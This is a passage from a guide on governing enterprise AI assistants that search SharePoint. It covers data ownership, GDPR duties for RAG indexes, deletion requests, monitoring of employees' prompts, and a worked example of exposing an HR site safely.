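In its white paper on rival products, Microsoft also recommends that outside assistants reading SharePoint query files live instead of keeping copies, check permissions at the time of each question, and quickly delete any stored copies when someone loses access. It also recommends letting customers choose which sites a connector reaches and export a log of the files it read. These rules are reasonable, and a buyer should apply them to Microsoft's own synced connectors too.

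Live queries also have a drawback: they depend on the search function of the system they query, whereas a vendor with its own copy can build a better index. A company might accept a synced copy of product manuals that everyone may read but insist on live access for contracts. Even a live query can pass file names and snippets to the vendor, so the assistant should have no access to a project whose name is secret.

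### Who is responsible

IT staff can see that a site is open to 5,000 people, but usually only the department that produces the files knows whether it should be, so the work needs several owners.

| Matter | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a document | The department that issues it | Marks the version in force, corrects errors and archives old versions |
| Permissions on a site | A named site owner in that department | Confirms twice a year who has access |
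| Approval of a new source | The source's owner, the security team and the data protection officer together | Check the need, the permissions and the legal basis |
| Logs of questions and answers | One or two named reviewers who manage none of the staff concerned | Read samples for errors and leaks, and for nothing else |
| A wrong answer | The manager of the assistant | Traces the cause and passes it to the document's owner, the search team or the vendor |
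| A leak | The security team | Closes access first, then finds out who saw the file |

The first two rows fail if nobody owns the files. Concentric AI counted an average of more than four million records per organisation that no system or person clearly managed, and more than two million that belonged to departed or inactive users. A simple rule is to bar the assistant from reading any source without a named owner.

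Central administrators can let site owners turn on or off the setting that hides their sites. Each change requires a written reason, and the system logs it. This lets people who know the files decide, but an owner may hide a site to avoid cleaning it up, so someone should review the list of hidden sites.

After a leak, the security team should usually remove the faulty access first, because hiding a large site can take days. If the file contained personal data, the data protection officer has to act as well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

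### Personal data in the index

On 17 October 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, announced guidance on RAG for companies and public bodies. The 18-page document, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, applies the GDPR's principles to each part of a RAG system.

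A company needs a legal basis to index personal data, because turning passages into lists of numbers and storing them counts as processing. It must also check whether indexing still serves the purpose for which it collected the data. For example, it is hard to justify giving an assistant a doctor's note collected to process sick pay. Companies should remove or anonymise personal data that the assistant does not need, and give each user a role that matches the purpose of the search. They may include health data and other specially protected data if they meet the legal conditions, since the data stay in the documents and the index and do not become part of the model unless the company trains it on them.

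The guidance assumes that an organisation runs the whole system itself and searches a vector database. It leaves out systems that fetch data by live queries and notes that further issues can arise when an outside provider runs part of the system. Customers of Copilot or Claude can apply the principles but have to work out much of the detail themselves. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's English summary, suggests replacing names with codes, keeping few logs and filtering what the search returns.

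Most organisations will also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they use. Datatilsynet considers one generally mandatory for generative AI that processes personal data, and wants a separate assessment for each task or group of similar tasks. NTNU had assessed Copilot as a whole, and the authority found that this did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies, but the customer still has to choose the tasks.

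### Correction, deletion and false statements about employees

Under the GDPR, employees can ask to see, correct or delete data about themselves. According to the German guidance, these rights cover the documents, the index, the questions and the answers. Correction and deletion are usually feasible there because each index entry can be found and removed separately, whereas removing a person's data from a language model remains largely unsolved.

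Suppose a former employee is entitled to have a grievance letter deleted. The company has to delete the original, any duplicates, the copy in each synced connector's store, and saved chats that quote the letter. If it deletes only the original, the assistant may go on quoting a duplicate. When someone asks to see their data instead, the export may be hard to read. Microsoft agreed with SLM, the Dutch government's office for dealing with large software suppliers, to look at a more useful format for these exports and to write a guide to reading them.

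False statements about people are harder to correct. A document's owner can fix an error in the document, but if the assistant misread a correct document, there is nothing in the file to fix and the same mistake may come back in the next answer. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The German authorities accept that RAG can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, and they expect organisations to check regularly that the documents are complete and current.

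SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, has raised this risk in each of its assessments of Copilot. The first, published in December 2024, found four high risks, and SURF advised institutions against using the product, according to the trade publication Computable. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) describes the second, from September 2025, which found two medium and nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers and Microsoft keeping usage data for 18 months. SURF then allowed limited use with many precautions and asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data.

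*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that SLM and SURF left that advice unchanged in May 2026 and that the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, adds that Copilot is the only AI product to have had a full assessment of this kind in the Netherlands. If so, the lack of similar findings about its rivals doesn't show that they are safer.

Copilot also has a filter meant to stop it from judging employees by their messages. For example, it should refuse to tell a manager which team member seems least committed. In 2025, Privacy Company listed the lack of information about this filter and of a way to adjust it among the reasons for the medium ratings, because a filter that removes too much makes answers incomplete.

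### Monitoring workers' questions

The questions people ask an assistant can reveal more than the files it reads. Someone who asks how to report a manager, or how much leave they can take after a miscarriage, has told the system something private. Copilot stores the exchange in the user's account. The *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* from New Zealand's Public Service Commission lists these stored prompts and answers as a risk that needs its own rules.

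At NTNU, administrators could also read the log. Datatilsynet thought the log would probably fall under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment. An exception for running the computer network might apply, because the log seemed to be mainly for checking the quality of the service. Another exception, for investigating security breaches, would depend on why the organisation kept the log. Other countries have different rules, but a log kept for quality checks should not become a record of which employee asked which question.

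This conflicts with the need to check a sample of real answers for unnoticed errors. A company can reduce the conflict by removing names before anyone reads the sample, deleting the raw log after a fixed period, and telling staff in advance who reads what. Removing names is not always enough, because in a small team the question itself may reveal who asked it.

### Should a firm of 5,000 connect its HR site?

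Suppose the company with the policy on working abroad has 5,000 employees, 60 of them in the personnel department. The department's HR site holds 12,000 files. About 300 are policies and guides for all staff. The others are salary lists, sickness records, disciplinary cases and drafts. A scan shows that everyone in the company can open 400 of these through old links.

Staff ask 1,500 questions a month that the 300 policies could answer. If 70% of the assistant's answers are right, and search and checking times are the same as in the earlier example, it saves 4.4 minutes per question, or 110 hours a month. Checking and sorting a file takes an average of 5 minutes.

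| Option | Work needed | Answers about HR rules | The 400 exposed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the site as it is | None | Yes | Anyone can get them by asking |
| Hide the site | Minutes | None, or answers from old copies elsewhere | Out of Copilot, but still open through the links |
| Check all 12,000 files, then connect | 1,000 hours | Yes, after the check | Closed, apart from any the checkers miss |
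| Move the 300 policies to a new site and limit the old site to the department | 25 hours | Yes | Closed to everyone outside the department |

The last option is the best. It pays for itself in about a week, compared with about nine months for checking every file. Checking would also leave 20 files exposed after 1,000 hours of work if the checkers missed one exposed file in 20. The company should hide the old site at once, then move the policies and limit access.

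After the move, line managers will no longer be able to open their teams' appraisal forms on the old site, so those forms need a separate place. The personnel officers would also like to use the assistant on their cases, which would mean no longer hiding the old site. Datatilsynet considers personnel work an especially high risk for this kind of tool, and an officer's draft reply to an engineer could include details from someone else's file. The old site should stay hidden until the department has assessed that use separately.

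Before the launch, the tester signs in as an engineer and asks about salaries, sickness and the draft that would cut the limit to 15 days. A quarter of the records in Concentric AI's sample were duplicated, so copies of the exposed files are probably on other sites too. If the company also uses Claude or ChatGPT, the tester repeats the questions there.

The new site contains little personal data beyond contacts' names, so the legal assessment can focus on the log of questions. The head of personnel owns the policies, and a named colleague owns the site's permissions. The old 20-day policy goes to the archive instead of the new site. If the company adopts the 15-day limit in July, the head of personnel has to replace the 30-day policy the same day and tell the testers to change the gold answer.
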